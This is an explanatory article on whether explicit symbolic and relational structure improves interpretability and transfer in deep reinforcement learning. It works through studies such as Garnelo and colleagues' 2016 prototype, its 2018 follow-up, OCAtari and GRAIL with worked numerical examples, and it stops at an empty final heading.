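# Symbolic reasoning in deep reinforcement learning: does explicit relational structure improve interpretability and transfer?

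## The question and the concepts it needs

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The resulting programs, called agents, have beaten top human players at Go and StarCraft II. But nobody can read off from a network's numerical weights why an agent acts as it does, and an agent that performs well often fails when its task changes slightly. Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023), in *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count both problems among the reasons why the method is still of limited use for real-world problems.

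One proposed solution is symbolic reasoning, in which the agent explicitly represents objects, the relations between them and rules about them in a form close to formal logic. Supporters claim that people should find such an agent easier to understand and that it should cope better with changed tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Yu, Ye and Zhuo, 2023) makes both claims, and illustrates the second with an agent that has learned to deliver both coffee and mail to an office. If the task changes to delivering either coffee or mail, an ordinary agent has no obvious way to reuse what it learned, whereas an agent that represents the two deliveries as separate parts can recombine them.

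Relational reinforcement learning, which used logical descriptions, dates from around 2001. The current line of work began with a 2016 proposal to combine symbolic reasoning with deep networks. A rival view is that a network trained on enough varied tasks may cope with change without built-in objects or rules.

### Learning from reward

*Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a block-moving task called UNSTACK. For example, four blocks, a to d, might start in a single tower on the floor, with a at the bottom. The agent has to put every block on the floor and can move a block only if nothing is on top of it.

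The arrangement of the blocks at any moment is the *state*, and moving a block is an *action*. After each action the environment returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. Suppose the reward is 1 for the move that completes the task and 0 for every other move. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The rule may specify a single action or assign probabilities to several.

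The agent tries to maximise the *discounted return*, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The shortest solution takes three moves and, with γ = 0.9, earns 0.9² = 0.81. A solution that wastes two moves earns 0.9⁴, about 0.66, so discounting favours the quicker policy.

Many methods work through the *Q-function*. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with correct Q-values for the best possible policy needs nothing else, since it can simply take the action with the highest value. Q-learning estimates these values from experience. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it makes this update, which Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives in its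 standard form:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, and the learning rate α sets the fraction of that gap each update closes. If every value starts at 0 and α is 0.5, the value of the finishing move rises to 0.5 the first time the agent makes it. The next time the agent makes the preceding move, which earns no reward, that move's value rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Over many attempts, the final reward raises the values of earlier moves, back to the opening one.

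The simplest form of Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. This is manageable for four labelled blocks, which have 73 possible arrangements, but ten blocks have almost 59 million, and a game screen has vastly more. The "deep" in deep reinforcement learning means that a neural network replaces the table, taking the state as input and computing the value. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Acharya, Raza and colleagues, 2023) points out that the agent can then also estimate values for states it has never encountered. The Deep Q-Network of 2015 approximates the Q-function this way. Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) alongside a value function (the critic) that rates its choices.

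The accuracy of the estimate for a new state depends on which states the network treats as alike, and that depends partly on how the state is described.

### Features and relations

A *propositional* description is a fixed list of features, each with a value. For the four blocks, it could be a list of sixteen true-or-false entries, from "a is on b" and "a is on c" through to "d is on the floor". The list doesn't show that "c is on b" and "d is on c" are cases of the same relation, so the agent may have to learn about each separately. A fifth block lengthens the list to 25 entries, and a network with sixteen inputs cannot take the other nine. A screen image is also propositional, because it is a fixed grid of colour values.

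A *relational* description records which objects exist and how they are related. It describes the tower with five facts: `on(a, floor)`, `on(b, a)`, `on(c, b)`, `on(d, c)` and `top(d)`. Placing a fifth block on the tower adds `on(e, d)` and replaces `top(d)` with `top(e)`, but the description still uses the same two predicates, `on` and `top`.

*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) sets out the logical terms for the parts of such a description, as used in reinforcement learning. A *predicate*, such as `on` or `top`, is a named relation or property that is true or false of objects. A *variable*, written as a capital letter such as X, can stand for any object. An *atom* is a predicate with its places filled, such as `on(X, Y)`. An atom without variables, such as `on(d, c)`, is a *ground atom*, or fact.

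Variables make general rules possible. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) gives this one for unstacking:

`move(X, floor) ← on(X, Y) ∧ top(X)`

Under this rule, if block X is on another block Y and X is at the top of a pile, then X moves to the floor. In the starting tower, only X = d and Y = c satisfy both conditions, so the rule yields `move(d, floor)`. It then applies to c and then to b, after which no block stands on another and the rule no longer applies. The same rule would unstack a tower of forty blocks, and most of the hope for transfer is based on this ability to work unchanged with more blocks.

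A rule of this shape is a *Horn clause*, specifically a definite clause, which draws a single conclusion from conditions joined by "and". The rule "A if B and C" is equivalent to "A or not B or not C". Written this second way, a definite clause has exactly one unnegated atom, while other Horn clauses have none. Restricting rules to a single conclusion lets a program reason mechanically by finding facts that match the conditions, adding the conclusion as a new fact, and repeating.

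Published policies do not always keep to the Horn form. Delfosse and colleagues test their agents on GetOut, a game where a character must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. One of their rules sends the agent right if it does not have the key and the key is to its right. The "does not" puts a second unnegated atom into the rule's "or" form, so the rule is not strictly Horn, though this makes it no harder to read.

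Readers can misread a rule if they don't know how its predicates are defined. In *Learning Rules from Rewards*, Y is meant to be another block. In *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, `on(X, Y)` also holds when Y is the floor, and under that definition the same unstacking rule would keep proposing to move blocks that are already down. Predicates in a video game are even further from the everyday meaning of their names. The GetOut agent's `closeby`, for example, is the output of a function that classifies the distance between two objects.

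### What "structure" can mean

Papers in this field use "structure" to mean at least four different things, and readers can easily credit one of them with the results of another.

The simplest explicit structure is a list of objects. An *object-centric agent* receives each object's type, position and perhaps colour or speed instead of raw pixels. Its input does not specify relations between the objects, and the rest of the agent may be an ordinary neural network.

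Other agents compute relations inside the network. *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a design that operates on a set of entities and repeatedly passes information between them, so that each entity's numerical representation comes to reflect the others. The architecture favours relational solutions, but the relations it computes have no names.

Explicit rules, like the one for unstacking, do have names in them, and a person can read, check or edit them.

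Finally, an agent can have an explicit model of cause and effect, a kind of *world model* that it uses to predict what its actions will do. A symbolic model lists the preconditions and effects of each action. For example, moving X onto Y requires that nothing stands on either block, and afterwards `on(X, Y)` is true. If the goal changes and the agent is now rewarded for building tall towers, the unstacking rule prescribes the wrong actions, but the model's predictions are as accurate as before, and the agent can use them to plan a tower.

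Surveys define their categories differently. Mohan and colleagues' "relational" category includes both first-order logic and neural networks that work on graphs. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, apply a stricter test, requiring an explicit symbolic representation whose defined operations take part in training or inference. Rules that choose actions meet this test, as does a symbolic world model that a planner uses. An object list on its own does not, and neither do the unnamed relations inside a network.

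These distinctions matter when interpreting experiments. Delfosse and colleagues gave their neural and logical agents the same kind of object-centric input, so that input cannot explain a difference in score between them. Comparing a rule-based agent that receives objects with a network that receives pixels changes both the input and the type of agent, and either could explain the result.

Each form of structure is also an *inductive bias*, an assumption that makes a learner favour some solutions over others. *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that such a bias both guides and restricts the search for a good policy. For example, if a task depends on colour and the agent's vocabulary has no predicate for colour, training cannot produce the right rule. Delfosse and colleagues concede that their method can match a neural policy only if someone supplies a sufficiently expressive set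 of predicates and entities.

### Readable policies and added explanations

"Interpretable" has two senses, which lead to quite different research. Either people can read the policy itself, or the policy stays opaque and someone explains it after training. Saulières uses the common labels *intrinsic* and *post-hoc* for these. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) frames the same contrast as two questions, "how does the model work?" and "what else can the model tell me?", and warns that the division is not absolute. It places *simulatability*, roughly whether a person could work through the whole model by hand, under the first question. Researchers have since devised measures of simulatability.

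GetOut supplies an example of each. The logical agent's rules are readable as they stand. Delfosse and colleagues also calculated, for a single moment of play, how strongly each input influenced the chosen action. For the logical agent, which was moving right, the influential inputs included the two one would hope for: it did not have the key, and the key was to its right. For a neural agent in the same state, the key's horizontal position scored 1.22 and the key's horizontal velocity 1.21. That is a post-hoc explanation, and a poor guide to why the agent moved, since the velocity of the key has no bearing on the decision. (These authors reserve "interpretable" for the readable rules and "explainable" for the influence scores. Saulières, by contrast, says "explanation" for both, so the words alone do not settle which sense an author has in mind.)

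In *distillation*, a simpler model learns to imitate a more complex one. Suppose a researcher trains a small decision tree to copy a network that plays a game. The tree is a readable policy if it then plays the game itself, but only an explanation of the network if the network keeps playing, and that explanation is wrong wherever the two disagree. Both approaches are common. Saulières lists 54 works that learn an understandable policy directly and 34 that fit an understandable imitation.

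The classification of relational networks is disputed. *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) classifies them as intrinsically interpretable because their architecture enforces interpretability. Delfosse and colleagues distinguish them from policies that encode relations in logic. The 2021 classification seems generous because, although a network built around entities may be easier to probe than one without them, nobody can read its policy from its weights.

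### What can change in a task

Interpretability and transfer need separate evidence because a policy may have one without the other. The rule `move(d, floor) ← on(d, c) ∧ top(d)` is easy to read, but it fails as soon as another block sits on d. A network that operates on sets of entities might handle towers of any height and still be unreadable.

The strictest test of transfer is *zero-shot transfer*, in which the agent faces a changed task without further training. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this is a class of problems, and that a method that improves generalisation in some settings could harm it in others. For symbolic agents, it helps to distinguish three kinds of change.

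The appearance may change while the task stays the same, as when someone repaints the blocks. Rules about `on` and `top` do not mention colour, so the risk is that the perception system may misdetect the repainted blocks, and the agent would then apply the rules to false facts.

*Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* tests transfer to new layouts and numbers of objects by swapping the top two blocks, splitting the tower into two columns and adding blocks. Rules with variables should handle these changes well, almost by construction.

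The dynamics or the goal may also change, so that actions have new effects or the agent is rewarded for something else. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates the difference with an agent that controls a building's temperature. The dynamics change if an agent trained in a residential building has to hold an office building at the same 22 °C, while the goal changes if the building stays the same but the target temperature is different. A fixed set of action rules has no built-in advantage under either change, though an accurate world model helps with a new goal.

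How well a method handles one kind of change to a task is poor evidence of how well it handles others. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested three standard deep reinforcement learning methods in small grid worlds, changing different components of the task one at a time. The methods' ranking depended on which component had changed, and no method was best in every case. The researchers conclude that any claim of robustness should specify the changes it is based on.

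Researchers often report the *generalisation gap*, which is the return on the training tasks minus the return on the test tasks. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent acting at random will probably have a gap of zero, and that the gap can also mislead when the test tasks are easier or harder than the training tasks. Studies that report the gap therefore also need to report the return on the test tasks.

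The available tests cover the three sorts of change unevenly. Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 environments, of which 42 vary the starting state, including layout, and 29 vary what the agent observes. Only 20 vary the reward and 19 vary the dynamics. One environment varies only the dynamics, and none varies only the reward.

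## The 2016 proposal and its first test

With a Q-table, an agent can't use what it learns about putting block c on block b when it has to put d on a. *Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Dzeroski, De Raedt and Blockeel, 1998) replaced the table with logic by combining Q-learning with inductive logic programming, a family of techniques for learning general rules from facts. The group had extended the method by 2001.

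The learned Q-function can be a decision tree whose questions contain variables. Suppose the goal is to put block A directly on block B, where A and B can stand for any two blocks, and finishing earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a small tree might look like this:

- If the action moves A onto B, its value is 1.
- Otherwise, if A and B are both clear after the action, its value is 0.9, because one more move finishes the job.
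- Otherwise, if exactly one block is still in the way after the action, its value is 0.81.

The tree doesn't refer to specific blocks, so it works for any pair, however many other blocks there are. The agent isn't told what its actions do and has to find out by trying them, but it can apply what it has learned to a different goal or a larger problem.

All of this depends on someone supplying the facts. That is easy in a simulated blocks world, because the simulator already stores where each block is, but a camera image or a game screen doesn't come with a list of facts. *Symbol grounding* is the problem of connecting a symbol like `on` to what it stands for in the agent's sensory input, and relational reinforcement learning left this problem to the programmer.

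### The case for a hybrid

Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016), in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, thought that deep learning could create the symbols that people had designed by hand. They regarded hand-made symbols as a main reason classical symbolic AI had disappointed, because such symbols get their meaning from their designers, miss the statistical detail of real images and cannot adapt to an unfamiliar environment.

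They were just as critical of deep agents, which they considered hard to interpret and easily disrupted by small changes to a task. They also argued that these agents learn slowly because they need very large amounts of data, and that they react to their input without planning or reasoning about causes.

The proposed remedy combines a neural "back end" that turns raw pixels into symbols with a symbolic "front end" that uses the symbols to choose actions. Both learn. Garnelo and colleagues set out four principles for the design.

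*Conceptual abstraction* means recognising a new situation as similar to an old one at the level of objects. A person who has played Pong, in which a paddle returns a ball, quickly recognises the paddle and ball in Breakout. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) instead has to learn the statistics of the new screen gradually.

*Compositional structure* means that the elements of a description can combine and recombine without limit, as they do in first-order logic. A logical formula can have any length, so a fixed-length list of numbers is not enough to represent one. Because perception is uncertain, the proposal calls for a probabilistic version of the logic.

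*Common-sense priors* are assumptions about the physical world that designers build into a system, for example, that space is mostly empty and that objects tend to persist and move along continuous paths.

*Causal reasoning* requires the agent to learn rules about what causes what, which it can then use to plan, look ahead or simulate actions without taking them.

### From pixels to a move

The prototype plays a simple game in which the agent, a plus sign, moves up, down, left or right around a screen of crosses and circles. It receives a reward of +1 for touching a cross and -1 for touching a circle, and the object then disappears. The game has four variants, two with only circles and two with both shapes. In each pair, one variant uses the same grid layout in every game and the other places the objects at random.

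The agent first has to find the objects. Garnelo and colleagues trained a small convolutional autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on 5,000 randomly generated images of game objects. Its compressed layer responds strongly where there is a shape. The program keeps the pixels with the strongest responses, ideally one per object, and compares their activation patterns. Objects with similar enough patterns get the same type, and an object that matches no existing type gets a new one. The researchers set the similarity threshold by hand.

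Next the agent has to work out which object in one frame is which object in the following frame. For each candidate pair the program computes a score:

L = w₁ · 1/(1 + d) + w₂ · T + w₃ · 1/(1 + ΔN)

d is the distance between the two positions, T is the learned probability that an object of the first type turns into one of the second, and ΔN is the difference between the two objects' neighbour counts. The weights are again set by hand. If they are all one third and T is 0.9, a cross that stays in place while one of its neighbours disappears scores (1 + 0.9 + 0.5)/3 = 0.8. A different cross three cells away, with the original number of neighbours, scores (0.25 + 0.9 + 1)/3, or about 0.72, so the program correctly classifies the cross as unmoved.

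The program then discards absolute positions. For each pair of objects within a fixed radius of each other, it records their relative position and how that changes between frames.

Finally, the agent learns by ordinary tabular Q-learning, but with a separate table for each pair of object types, such as the agent and crosses or the agent and circles. To choose a move, it looks up every nearby object in the relevant table, adds the values for each action and takes the action with the largest sum. The 2016 paper prints the Q-learning update rule with a misplaced bracket, so that γ also multiplies the old value. This is presumably a slip, because taken literally it would make a distant cross worth as much as a near one.

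Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, a cross lies two cells up, a circle lies one cell to the right, and each table holds the correct values for its own type of object. If the agent moves up, it can collect the cross on its second move, which is worth 0.9, and avoid the circle, which contributes 0. Moving right collects the circle immediately, for a reward of −1, and leaves the cross three moves away, where it is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. The total for moving right is −0.271, so the agent moves up.

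The tables are small. Take a layout with eight crosses and eight circles. Each object is either still there or gone, which makes 65,536 combinations even before counting the agent's own position, and a different layout would need a different table. If the radius covers three cells in each direction, an object can be in only 48 places relative to the agent. With four moves and two tables, that comes to 384 entries, and they are the same entries in every layout. (The real prototype needs somewhat more, since its states also record changes between frames.)

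The sums also make individual decisions easy to trace. When the agent goes up, for example, anyone can see that the cross contributed 0.9 to that choice and the circle nothing. Garnelo and colleagues call this a step towards transparency, which seems fair. In their abstract, they go further and credit the system with symbolic rules that people can easily understand. But the prototype learns tables of numbers, and the researchers did not test how well people could follow them.

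### Where adding values goes wrong

If one cross is two cells to the agent's left and another is two cells to its right, moving left scores 0.9 for the left cross and 0.729 for the right one, or 1.629 in total. No sequence of moves earns that much, because the agent must walk four cells back after collecting the left cross. It collects the left cross on its second move and the right cross on its sixth, for a return of 0.9 + 0.9⁵, or about 1.490.

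The sum is too high because each value is correct only if the agent heads straight for that one object afterwards, and it cannot head for both. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, traced the error to the order of two operations. The true value of a state comes from picking one next move and adding up its value for all the objects. Using separate tables means picking the best next move for each object and then adding the values. That total is never lower than the true value, and it is higher whenever no single move is best for every object.

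With two crosses the error does no harm, since left and right are equally good, but a third can leave the agent stuck. Laroche and colleagues put fruits two cells to the north, east and west of an agent with a wall to its south. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two, for a score of 0.9 + 2 × 0.729 = 2.358. Pushing against the wall keeps all three fruits two moves away, for a score of 3 × 0.81 = 2.43. The agent therefore pushes against the wall forever, as it would with any discount factor between 0.5 and 1.

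They also found the problem in practice, in a maze game called Pac-Boy with 75 possible fruit positions and two ghosts. With a separate learner for each fruit position and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 fixed this and gave nearly optimal play, but it also made a fruit ten moves away worth less than a thousandth of an adjacent one. When the researchers added noise to the rewards, the agent could no longer detect distant fruit reliably.

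A more principled solution is to make each learner's values reflect the move that the combined agent will actually make next. Laroche and colleagues proved that this leads to the best possible policy if every learner receives the full state. But the 2016 prototype's tables are small because they do not contain the full state. The guarantee does not hold with partial information, although the method still did well in Pac-Boy.

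### What the first experiments showed

Garnelo and colleagues trained 20 agents for up to 1,000 epochs of 100 moves each and compared them with a DQN on the two variants that contain both shapes. Their main measure was the percentage of collected objects that were crosses, so an agent that ignores shape should get about 50%.

| Training layout | Test layout | Symbolic agent | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
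| Fixed grid | Fixed grid | about 70% | 100% |
| Random | Random | about 70% | about 50% |
| Fixed grid | Random | about 70% | about 50% |

The DQN did clearly better than the symbolic agent on the fixed grid. It learned that moving diagonally down the screen would hit only crosses, which kept working because the layout never changed. This route was a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts success in training but is not what the task is about, and it was useless once the objects moved. The symbolic agent took about 200 epochs to reach an effective policy on random layouts. It did about as well on them after training only on the fixed grid, which is the more important result for transfer.

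This result quantified a claim that had until then rested mostly on argument, but the result is easy to overinterpret.

Garnelo and colleagues reported the percentage of collected objects that were crosses because an agent that takes ten crosses and nine circles gets the same score as one that takes a single cross and nothing else. But the percentage overrates an agent that collects almost nothing. The symbolic agent's 70% is also not very good in absolute terms, since three in every ten objects it picked up were circles and the game consists mostly of avoiding circles.

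The two agents also differed in both input and learning method. One received object types and relative positions, ignored distant objects and learned with tables, while the other received pixels and learned with a deep network. Relative positions alone might account for much of the transfer, because "a cross two cells up" is the same state in every layout. The study did not include a DQN given the same list of nearby objects, which would have helped to separate the effect of the input from the effect of the tables. The researchers also say that ignoring distant objects can leave the agent with a policy that is only locally optimal, and that the limited view can trap it among circles.

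Pre-training also complicates the comparison. The 5,000 pre-training images amount to 50 epochs of play that the learning curves leave out, though this is few compared with the 1,000 epochs in which the DQN failed to learn the random game. More importantly, the images showed objects scattered across the screen. When the agents were tested on transfer from grid to random layouts, the symbolic agent's perception had already trained on scattered objects, while the DQN had trained only on the grid. The symbolic agent's transfer was therefore zero-shot only for its policy, not for the whole system.

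The DQN might also have needed more training, since Garnelo and colleagues say it could eventually learn the random game if trained on it. They expected that it would never learn that game from training on the grid alone, but did not run the experiment long enough to confirm this.

The prototype tests the four principles unevenly. It relies heavily on common-sense priors, which appear in the tracking score, the radius and the assumption that things that look alike behave alike. It makes modest use of abstraction and composition, through object types and offsets that can occur in any combination. There is hardly any causal reasoning. The agent does not plan or predict, and its tables hold expected returns, which a DQN also computes. The perception task was also easy, with three plain shapes on a uniform background and nothing moving except the agent. Garnelo and colleagues describe the back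 end as relatively shallow, admit that the front end does very little high-level reasoning, and call the system a first step.

### Adding "common sense"

*Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense* (d'Avila Garcez, Dutra and Alonso, 2018) rebuilt the agent in simplified form. It left out perception and gave the program each object's type and position directly, which makes it easier to see what the learning contributes. The paper identified two weaknesses and changed one line of the algorithm to address each.

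One weakness of the 2016 update is that it credits every table with the reward r, whichever object caused it. Suppose the agent moves up onto a cross while a circle lies to its right. The circle table then also records +1, as if the circle had made moving up rewarding. On a fixed grid, the same coincidences can recur in game after game. In the new version, a nonzero reward updates only the entry for the object the agent is touching.

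The other weakness is the plain sum. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues divide each object's value by the square of its distance d from the agent before adding:

next action = the a that maximises Σ Q(s, a) / d²

Suppose one cross is one cell above the agent and two more are four cells below it, one a column to the left and the other a column to the right. With a discount factor of 0.9, the plain sum gives 1 + 2 × 0.531 = 2.063 for moving up and 0.81 + 2 × 0.656 = 2.122 for moving down. The agent therefore moves away from the adjacent cross, although taking it first earns more overall. Dividing each cross's value by its squared distance from the agent, which is 17 for each far cross, gives scores of about 1.06 for up and 0.89 for down, so the agent takes the near cross.

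The division is a less strict version of the 2016 radius, since distant objects still count, but only a little. It does not remove the paralysis that Laroche and colleagues described. In their example, the three fruits are equally far away, so dividing by the same number still leaves pushing against the wall as the top-ranked action. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is not guaranteed to work in every situation.

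They trained agents on a fixed grid and tested them on random layouts with no further learning. Nearly 100% of the objects that the new agent collected were positive, compared with the 2016 paper's reported 70% for the original symbolic agent and 50% for the DQN. The new agent also had higher accumulated scores, which matter because an overcautious agent can collect few objects and still have a high percentage. Each of the two changes helped on its own, but only the combination reached this level on all the tasks.

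Their rebuilt version of the original agent, without the two changes, scored only 15% in the same transfer test. This is far below chance because the agent collected nothing in many runs, which lowered the average. It had object types and relative positions, which are supposed to make transfer easy. The rebuilt agent is not an exact copy, so its failure does not refute the 70% reported in 2016. The gap between the two results may come from the radius, which the description of the rebuilt agent does not mention. Either way, a symbolic description of the screen was not enough, and the rules for assigning credit and combining values accounted for most of the improvement.

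The DQN results are less reliable, and they are weak evidence about deep networks in general because they differ so much between two studies of the same game. DQN reached 100% on the fixed grid in the 2016 study but did poorly on it in the 2018 experiments. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues attribute the poor performance to settings they had not tuned extensively.

They also published a case in which their symbolic agents fail. They trained the agents on a tiny layout with one positive and one negative object, where going up and to the right led to the positive one. In a second layout, where that route was still safe, the agents collected the positive object and avoided the negative one. In a third, the negative object lay on the route, and the agents hit it in every episode before reaching the positive one. An ordinary Q-learner did better, moving at random because it had learned nothing useful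 for this layout.

This happened because the tables store a value for each combination of relative position and action, and in training the agent had never moved up from directly below a negative object. It had learned that certain moves near such an object were bad, but had no way to conclude that touching one from any direction is bad. The logical trees of 1998 could express that rule with a variable. An explicit model of what contact does could also express it. The principle of causal reasoning had called for such a model, but neither version of the agent contained one.

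Later work has divided the work between neural networks and symbolic methods in other ways. In *SymDQN*, Amador and Gierasimczuk (2025) use a deep Q-network for learning and guide its policy with modules built from Logic Tensor Networks, a framework that combines logical statements with neural networks. Garnelo and Shanahan (2019), two of the researchers behind the 2016 proposal, aimed mainly to discover objects and relations in raw data in *Reconciling deep learning with symbolic artificial intelligence*, a step the 2018 experiments had skipped. In *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture*, Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues (2020) built the relations into a neural network that learns from pixels.

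## Getting objects and relations from perception

Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, give this rule for Kangaroo, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders between platforms to reach a child at the top:

`go_right(X) ← type(X, agent) ∧ type(Y, ladder) ∧ left_of(X, Y)`

Before the rule can apply to an Atari screen, a program has to find the objects, measure properties such as type and position, and use them to work out whether `left_of` holds for each pair. An error at any step can mislead the agent even though the rule still looks sensible.

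### Finding the objects

The most reliable method for Atari games reads objects from the console's memory rather than from the screen. The console has 128 bytes of memory, which the emulator exposes. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) worked out where 44 games store their objects. They let agents play while a simple vision program tracked objects by colour and usual position, then looked for bytes that changed with each object. They also altered bytes by hand and watched what moved on the screen.

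The resulting tool, OCAtari, lists each object's category, position, size and colour, plus extras such as the direction the player faces in Skiing. It leaves out the background, including the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, which an agent has to learn about in some other way. Reading memory is on average 50 times faster than running the vision program, but it only works in a simulator, so a robot that relies on a camera can't use it.

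Supervised detectors, such as YOLO and Mask R-CNN, learn from images in which people have marked and labelled the objects. They output a set of labelled boxes, which is close to the input a rule takes, but an unfamiliar kind of scene usually requires new labelled images.

Slot-based methods don't need labels. Slot attention first turns the image into a grid of features. Over several rounds, it divides these features among a fixed number of vectors, called slots, which start with random values. The more of a feature one slot gets, the less is left for the others. A decoder then rebuilds the image from the slots, and training adjusts the whole network to reduce the difference between the rebuilt image and the original. Ideally, each slot ends up describing one object. But a slot is still an unnamed list of numbers, so another step has to extract the object's type and position from it.

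General segmentation models, such as Segment Anything, can outline objects in kinds of images they were not specifically trained on. They save most of the labelling work, but something else has to identify which outline is a ladder.

OCAtari compares memory reading with two unsupervised detectors, SPOC and SPACE, on seven games. It uses the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the real objects and reports few false ones. Memory reading averaged 94%, SPOC 77% and SPACE 31%. Atari objects are often only a few pixels across, and SPOC scored only 40% in Tennis. SPACE dates from 2020 and SPOC from 2022, so newer detectors may do better. The 94% probably understates how accurate memory reading is, because the reference was the vision program's output, and that program cannot detect blinking or hidden objects.

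Detection errors compound when an agent needs to find more than one object. If a detector finds each object 77% of the time, independently, it finds both the player and the ladder in only about 59% of frames. At 94%, the figure is about 88%. An agent can fill some gaps by remembering earlier frames, but rules that depend on an object's absence are riskier. In Kangaroo, GRAIL hands control to its logical rules when `nothing_around` is true, and an undetected monkey could make it true just when the agent is in danger.

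Neither *OCAtari* nor *GRAIL* tested how much score an agent loses as detection gets worse. Most of the field avoids this question. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, observe that most neuro-symbolic reinforcement learning uses environments that supply the symbols directly. Many headline results for rule-based agents therefore come from agents with near-perfect object lists.

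### From measurements to truth values

A *valuation function* takes the measured properties of objects and returns how strongly a predicate holds, usually as a number from 0 to 1. The obvious test for `left_of` is whether the player's horizontal position is smaller than the ladder's. But that test jumps straight from 0 to 1, so a tiny adjustment to it usually changes nothing, and gradient-based training cannot tell which way to adjust it. A smooth version avoids this:

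v(Δx) = 1 / (1 + e^(kΔx)), where Δx = (x_player − x_ladder) / W

W is the width of the screen and k sets how sharply the value changes. If the screen is 160 pixels wide, k is 20, and the player is 40 pixels to the left of the ladder, then Δx is −0.25 and `left_of` has a value of 0.99. The value is 0.5 when the player and ladder have the same horizontal position, and 0.27 when the player is 8 pixels to the right. If the program computes "and" by multiplying, as is common, and the types of both objects are certain, the Kangaroo rule applies with a strength of 0.99 when the player is 40 pixels to the left.

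This function is still wrong for Kangaroo, because a ladder to the right is only useful if it is on the same platform. One fix is to multiply v by a second factor, e^(−(Δy/h)²), where Δy is the vertical distance as a fraction of the screen's height. With h = 0.1, a ladder that is higher by a fifth of the screen's height gets a factor of 0.02, so it has almost no effect on the rule.

The same fix would be harmful in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine to rescue divers and "left of the diver" should hold at any depth. In Skiing, the player has to pass between pairs of flags, so the relevant position is the midpoint of each pair. Human players make these adjustments without thinking, but BlendRL, which GRAIL builds on, needs a programmer to write the functions for each game.

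### Learning what "left of" means

GRAIL replaces the hand-written functions with small neural networks of about 2,300 weights each. A network takes the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects and returns a truth value. It learns partly from the game's reward, which reaches it through the rules that use its predicate.

Reward alone might produce a meaning that no person would recognise, so GRAIL adds a second signal. A language model, either GPT-4o or Claude 4 Sonnet, writes a short program for each predicate that expresses a generic idea of, say, "left". Training compares the learned value v with this proxy's value p at 2,401 offsets spread over a grid, and averages the following penalty over offsets and predicates:

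L_align = −[p log v + (1 − p) log(1 − v)]

Where the proxy's value is 1, a learned value of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a learned value of 0.1 costs 2.30. A network that has swapped left and right therefore incurs a large penalty over most of the grid. The full loss, which training tries to minimise, is:

L = L_reward + (1 − g·t/T) · c · L_align

L_reward is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, c sets the weight of the alignment term, and t/T is the fraction of training completed. With g = 1, the alignment term gradually falls to zero by the end of training, and with g = 0 it keeps its full weight.

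The two terms conflict because the proxy is generic. If c is too large, the network stays close to a definition that doesn't suit the game, and if c is too small, it can drift towards any meaning that earns reward. In Kangaroo, agents reached more goals as their predicates moved away from the proxies, and fading out the alignment term sped up learning. The language model's definition was therefore useful mainly as a starting point.

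Shindo and colleagues first trained the predicates in simplified games, with no enemies, fixed rules and rewards only for the main goals. These are the average scores for two of the games:

| Source of the predicates' meanings | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 3,683 | 983 |
| GPT-4o's proxies, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude's proxies, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
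| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 3,625 | 981 |

A neural network playing from pixels scored 1,045 and 453. GRAIL with Claude nearly matched the hand-written functions in both games. The alignment term helped greatly in Kangaroo but very little in Seaquest, where reward alone was almost enough. In Skiing, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better, GRAIL improved on Claude's proxies (−5,021 against −5,388) but did slightly worse than GPT-4o's (−5,253 against −5,171).

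For the full games, the researchers froze the learned predicates, brought back the enemies and trained a neural policy to work alongside the rules. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude scored highest of all methods, at 8,155, but reached the child only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for the agent with hand-written functions. In Seaquest, the agent with hand-written functions scored highest, at 4,706, but never completed the task of rescuing six divers, while GRAIL with GPT-4o completed it about once per episode. The learned and hand-written predicates therefore led to quite different behaviour in the full games, although they had looked interchangeable in the simplified ones.

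GRAIL automates only the last step in turning pixels into facts. OCAtari supplies the objects, and the rules and predicate names also come from outside training.

### When a symbol means something else

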